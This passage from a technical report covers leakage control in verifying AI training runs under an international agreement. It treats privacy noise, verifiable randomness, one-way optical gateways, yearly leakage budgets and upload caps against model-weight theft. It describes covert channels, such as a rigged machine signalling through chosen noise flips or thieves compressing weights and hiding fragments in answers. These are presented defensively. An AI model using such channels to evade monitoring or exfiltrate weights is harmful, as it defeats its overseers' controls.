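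Adding noise makes the alarm less sensitive. At ε = 2.2, a threshold of about 20 failures keeps the chance of any false alarm in a thousand audits to about 1%. An audit with 30 failures would set off the alarm 99.7% of the time, but one with three would almost certainly pass. Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that half as much noise on each count is enough if changing one item can't raise some counts while lowering others. This condition holds here because turning an honest record into a false one can only add failures, so the threshold could drop to about 12.

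Adding noise gives the design as a whole little extra protection, because stopping at the first failure already limits the leakage from a thousand audits to 10 bits.

### Too many accurate answers

Noise does not protect confidential data if the verifier can ask enough questions and the answers are too accurate. Dinur and Nissim proved this in 2003. They considered a database of n records, each with a secret 0 or 1, and an observer who can ask how many 1s any chosen group of records contains. In training verification, a 1 might mean that a document came from a particular source.

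Suppose the observer asks how many 1s are in every possible group of records, and every answer is within E of the truth. The observer can then rule out any candidate database whose count differs from an answer by more than E. For any remaining candidate, consider the group of records where it has a 1 but the true database has a 0. The true count for this group is zero, and the candidate's count is the size of the group. Both are within E of the same answer, so the group contains at most 2E records. The same argument limits the opposite errors to 2E, so any remaining candidate gets at most 4E records wrong. With 1,000 records and answers accurate to within 10, the observer recovers at least 960 records correctly.

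Asking about every group would take 2^1,000 questions. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that a practical number of random questions can recover almost all the records if the errors are much smaller than √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 records. The proof doesn't depend on how the environment generates the noise. A prover therefore has to limit the number of counts it releases or accept errors that grow with the number of questions.

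### Noise set by a limit on information

PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy doesn't require a definition of neighbours. *PAC Privacy* (2022) introduced it as a way to protect any computation without analysing how that computation works. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the secret, and the method adds enough noise to keep the mutual information between the secret and the output below a limit β. Mutual information is the Shannon leakage from earlier in the report, so the secret can be an entire architecture.

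*PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) gives the noise for an output of d numbers as roughly proportional to √(d/β), where β is the leakage limit. Halving the limit therefore requires about 41% more noise. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) explains that an output that already meets the limit needs no noise. The verdict with a 99% chance of passing leaks 0.081 bits, so it would need no noise under a limit of 0.1 bits.

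The limit also bounds the chance of a correct guess, though less tightly than a limit of the same number of bits on min-entropy leakage would. If all versions of the 28-bit architecture sketch are equally likely, 0.2 bits of mutual information could raise the chance of guessing the right one from one in 268 million to about 1%. With 0.2 bits of min-entropy leakage, the chance could rise by only 15%, to about one in 234 million.

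Rival governments would have trouble agreeing on the distribution. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) states that the guarantee assumes one, and a verifier with better intelligence than the distribution allows for could learn more than β suggests. Long audits are also difficult, because a finished training run is a fixed secret and a verifier would usually want to choose its questions as it goes. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier rules for adding up the leakage either required questions fixed in advance or a fresh secret at every step, or gave a total that grew with the square of the number of questions.

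### Who draws the noise

A prover that draws the noise can turn a failure into a pass and blame chance, while a verifier that draws it can subtract it and recover the true answer. A rigged machine could also use the noise to send messages. If 1,000 checks should all pass and both sides expect noise to flip 100 of the verdicts, the machine could send about 464 bits by choosing which 100 to flip, enough for sixteen copies of the architecture sketch. Without noise, those 100 failures would look suspicious.

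Biswas and Cormode solve this by mixing secret and public coins:

1. The prover chooses a secret bit, commits to it, and proves in zero knowledge that it is 0 or 1.
2. The two sides flip a public coin together, by committing to random numbers and then revealing them, as the network taps do for packet headers.
3. If the coin shows 1, the prover's bit changes. Otherwise it stays the same.
4. After many such rounds, the prover adds the resulting bits to the true count and publishes the total. The verifier makes the same changes to the commitments and checks that they match the total.

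Each resulting bit is random even if the prover chose its own bits unfairly, but only the prover knows the resulting bit's value. In a test with a million records and 262,144 random bits, all the steps took about 19 seconds in total, not counting network delays.

This method adds more noise than the Laplace distribution would at the same ε. By their formula, ε = 2.2 with δ of one in a million takes about 300 coins, whose sum has a standard deviation of 8.7, compared with 0.64 for Laplace noise. In *VDDP*, Sun and He (2025) designed a verifiable version of Laplace noise restricted to whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors that can leak information. They report proofs from 50 times to 4 million times faster than with the coin method, which took over 30 minutes at ε = 0.001. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) reports an attack on protocols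 in which several parties jointly draw standard noise and then scale it up, and proposes a secure replacement.

Other recent designs also combine randomness from several sources. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), a client must commit to its data and its share of the randomness before seeing the server's share. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes using the public random bits that NIST releases every minute. A rival state that distrusts an American source could combine those bits with its own, and the result would be random as long as either source is.

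Proving that the noise came from a certain seed isn't enough if the prover can choose the seed. If the noise flips 10% of results, the prover would need only about ten tries to find a seed that turns a failure into a pass. The system by Repetto and colleagues takes the seed as a private input, and they suggest generating the randomness inside the proof if the parties might cheat.

The software that generates the noise also needs checking. In 2026, Sun and He reported a way to hide backdoors in differential privacy libraries. Such a backdoor can weaken the protection by any amount, and no outsider can feasibly tell the altered output from the real one. They recommend zero-knowledge proofs that the program drew its noise correctly.

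In Cankaya's evaluation environment, the machines must give identical outputs, so they would all need the same noise. Each side could commit to a share of the noise's random seed in advance, and the machines could combine the shares inside the environment. The verifier's machine would then have access to the noise, but it already has the true verdict.

With the coin method, a prover that foresees an unfavourable result can withdraw before publishing it. Biswas and Cormode don't treat this as a breach, because the other side notices and ignores the output. A treaty would have to count a withdrawal as a failed check, since a cheating prover could otherwise keep withdrawing until the noise produced a pass.

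## Enforcing a limit on total leakage

Noise, rounding and padding each limit leakage through one channel. The prover also needs a leakage budget, an agreed limit on the total bits that may reach the verifier over a period such as a year. A limit built into the cables holds whatever the software does, whereas someone who has rigged a machine to leak could also rig a program on it to miscount the bits.

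### How a verdict leaves the building

Cankaya wants both sides to inspect only parts with no electronics capable of making decisions.

1. The verifier's challenge enters through a one-way optical fibre. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no light source. The prover watches both ends, so it would notice any light travelling the wrong way.
2. Splitters copy every input to all three machines. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory at a moment's notice.
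3. Each machine reaches its own verdict, and more splitters copy the three outputs so that the machines can compare them. Nothing leaves unless all three match.
4. The prover's gateway converts the agreed output from light into an electrical signal and back into new light. This removes anything the verifier's machine may have hidden in the colour or strength of the original light. The gateway sends the new signal in batches or at random moments.
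5. A last splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's machine, which checks that the gateway changed nothing. Both sides receive the same message.

Batching doesn't hide how many messages each batch contains. For their network gateway, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a sender could convey up to 19 bits every 10 milliseconds just by varying the number of packets. They therefore propose fixing that number. The evaluation environment could similarly send exactly one message of fixed length at each agreed time.

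If the gateway also discards any message that isn't on an agreed list, the cable's capacity is easy to calculate. With 1,000 releases a year and three permitted messages ("pass", "fail" and "no verdict"), the cable can carry at most 1,585 bits a year, even if every machine inside is malicious.

### When two machines share a flaw

If the verifier rigs its machine to release the wrong message, its output won't match the output of the prover's and third party's machines, so no verdict comes out. But if those two machines share a flaw that the verifier can exploit, the verifier can make all three output the same wrong message. Similarly, if the verifier's and third party's machines share a flaw that the prover can exploit, the prover can get a false claim accepted.

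Each side is therefore safe as long as either its own machine or the third party's works properly. If each machine had a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 10,000. If one flaw in ten also affected the other machine, that chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

Cankaya therefore wants the machines to have independently sourced parts and little shared code. This may be hard, because all three have to reproduce the same rounding errors, and the easiest way to do that is to share the software that imitates the original chips. Cankaya cites an earlier design, SAFER PATH, that was meant to spread work over different kinds of processor, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip.

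A shared flaw can't leak more information through the cable than the agreed messages allow, which is a good reason to keep the list of messages short. It could still make a machine send signals through the power line, which the gateway doesn't control.

### Upload limits for model weights

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) proposes a similar way to protect AI companies from hackers. Model weights are so large that a cap on all data leaving the servers could make them very slow to steal, even for a hacker who controls every computer inside. Greenblatt imagines a building with one entrance and an upload cable that physically can't carry the weights quickly. Several independent monitors would count the data, and some would be built using unusual manufacturing processes to avoid hidden backdoors. He gave the scheme about a 25% chance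 of cheaply preventing any theft that didn't involve a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

The cap can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that a large AI company sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. With a cap at that level, a thief would need about a day to send out the model. Greenblatt had suggested putting a weaker model at both ends of the cable and sending only what is needed to correct its predictions. Rinberg and colleagues found that compressing text this way could extend the time needed to about 10 days, or 20 if the model also rewrote its answers more briefly. They add that Anthropic already limits uploads as part of its defences.

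Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model attempts a problem, asks a stronger model ten yes/no questions and revises its attempt. On harder tests, this corrected 7–38% of the small model's wrong answers, so the method isn't reliable enough to use. But it suggests how much ten bits can help someone who already knows most of the answer, as a rival AI developer would.

Thieves can compress data too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank weights by a factor of 16 with little loss of ability. A thief could also hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reader calculated that if each user session leaked 128 bytes, a 0.64-terabyte model would leak out in about five months at a billion sessions a month.

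*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to limit such hiding by checking how likely it is that the claimed model honestly produced each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from its results that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity would leak 40 million bits per second, or a terabyte in under three days. Exact replay could reduce the leak much further.

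An evaluation environment doesn't serve customers, so its cap can be far lower. Even 1,000 releases a day, each with three possible messages, would need only 1,585 bits a day, about one five-billionth of a terabyte a day.

### A budget for one year

The table applies the limits from earlier sections to one evaluation environment. It assumes 1,000 checks a year and ten zero-knowledge proofs about one training run, with commitments arriving all year.

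| Channel | Looser rule | Bits per year | Stricter rule | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1,000 separate results | 1,000 | stop at the third failure | 27.3 |
| Faults | tolerate up to ten | 78 | stop at the third fault | 27.3 |
| Running time | five time classes | 2,322 | every verdict waits for the longest class | 0 |
| Proof size | each proof has its own size | 32 | one size for all ten | 3.2 |
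| Metadata | one batch of commitments a day, full or empty | 365 | dummy commitments fill every batch | 0 |
| Total without emissions | | 3,797 | | 57.8 |
| Emissions | 1,000 bits per second | 32 billion | one bit per day | 365 |

Emissions leak more than everything else in both columns, so careful rules for verdicts do little to reduce total leakage if the room is badly shielded. Even limiting emissions to one bit per day requires the ratio of −141 decibels calculated earlier, and one bit per year would require about −167 decibels.

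Adding the rows overstates the total for three reasons. First, a check that ends in a fault can't also return a failure, and under the stricter rules the third problem of either kind ends the checks, so counting the possible transcripts for verdicts and faults together gives 46.5 bits instead of 54.6. Second, two channels can reveal the same fact. Running time and proof size both grow with the size of the model, so a rival that has learned the size from one learns less from the other. Third, each figure is a capacity, which a channel reaches only if someone uses it as efficiently as possible, and an honest prover that passes every check leaks much less.

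The total could also be too low. It leaves out any channel nobody thought of, and the emissions row uses Shannon's measure, which doesn't cap the chance of a lucky guess as tightly as counting outcomes does.

Even without emissions, the total in the stricter column is large enough to contain the 28-bit architecture sketch twice. If the checks stopped at the first failure or fault, there would be only 2,001 possible transcripts, which could leak at most 11 bits. Including what the proof size leaks, a rival's chance of guessing the sketch would then be at most about one in 15,000. But the equipment would have to be extremely reliable, because even one random fault per 10,000 checks would give an honest prover about a 10% chance of an early stop each year.

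A yearly budget also resets each year, so leaks about the same finished run can add up. Under the stricter rules, three years of checks could reveal up to 173 bits about one run, again not counting emissions. A prover should therefore set a limit for each run as well as for each year. If it has several evaluation environments, they need to share that limit. Cankaya hasn't settled whether each data centre should have its own environment or several should share one. Separate environments keep the records on site, while a shared one leaves fewer places to guard but requires moving the data.

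The two sides also have to agree on what happens when leakage reaches the limit. If the checks stop, a cheating prover could cause faults until it reaches the limit, then break the rules unobserved. If the checks continue, total leakage can exceed the limit. Cankaya proposes investigating when faults exceed the agreed rate, and lists as an open question how much leakage from faults and repeated checks would be acceptable.

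### What one kilobit per second means

The looser figure for emissions comes from MIRI's defences for the prover's own servers. These defences are meant to stop the prover from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, not to protect a room where the verifier's machine reads the prover's records.

At one kilobit per second, compressing the weights 16 times would cut the time needed to leak a trillion-parameter model from about 250 years to 16. Smaller models would take less time to leak at the same rate. By MIRI's figures, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters at five kilobits per second would take over three years.

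But one kilobit per second adds up to 3.9 gigabytes a year. At that rate, the training code (10^7 to 10^8 bits) would take 3 to 28 hours to leak, and a few hundred bits of design information would take less than a second.

### How much leakage is acceptable

Cankaya takes the strictest position, that even a few leaked bits can matter when the verifier's own machine handles the prover's records. The room may need only three racks, so it is practical to guard it with extreme caution, unlike a whole data centre. Cankaya still accepts an agreed rate of faults, each of which can leak a bit, and would switch the design to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

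Under a more relaxed standard, leaking kilobits per second is acceptable for the weights, but not for algorithms or private text in customers' requests, which can be much shorter than the weights. To protect these, the prover could own the machines that repeat the work and show the verifier only hashes of the inputs and outputs. This removes the verifier's machine as a source of leaks, but the verifier can't read the program and has to judge it from outside, for example by limiting how much data and computing each piece of work may use. It is still uncertain whether such limits can reliably rule out hidden training.

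The most open approach is to publish most of these secrets. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The preferred arrangement in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* is to publish nearly all AI algorithms, code and experiments, but keep weights, some datasets and some hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) hidden. The transparency plan also caps uploads from research data centres at about one megabyte per second and publishes a copy of all outgoing data on the internet.

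The plan gives several reasons for this openness. Outside experts could find mistakes in a company's argument that its AI is safe, and more people could search the records for violations. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their rivals could see them immediately. However, secret projects would get the algorithms too. The plan accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects, and it would also limit the development of new algorithms.

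The paper also argues that secrecy probably wouldn't work, because people can memorise algorithms and take them home. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred arrangement and 47% if the two governments released only filtered reports. Even if researchers and auditors had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with the outside, an estimated 14% would still leak.

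These estimates are a reason not to spend heavily on enforcing a very small leakage limit at a site where hundreds of people come and go. They are a weaker reason not to do so for the evaluation environment, which can run without staff and whose leaks go straight to a rival. If both governments accepted Plan A's openness, most of the rows in the table would stop mattering, but the weights would still need protection. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, a thief with the whole link could copy out a one-terabyte model in 12 days, though the public copy would make that hard to hide. The hidden hyperparameters would be even more exposed, because they are short enough to leak almost at once under the same cap.
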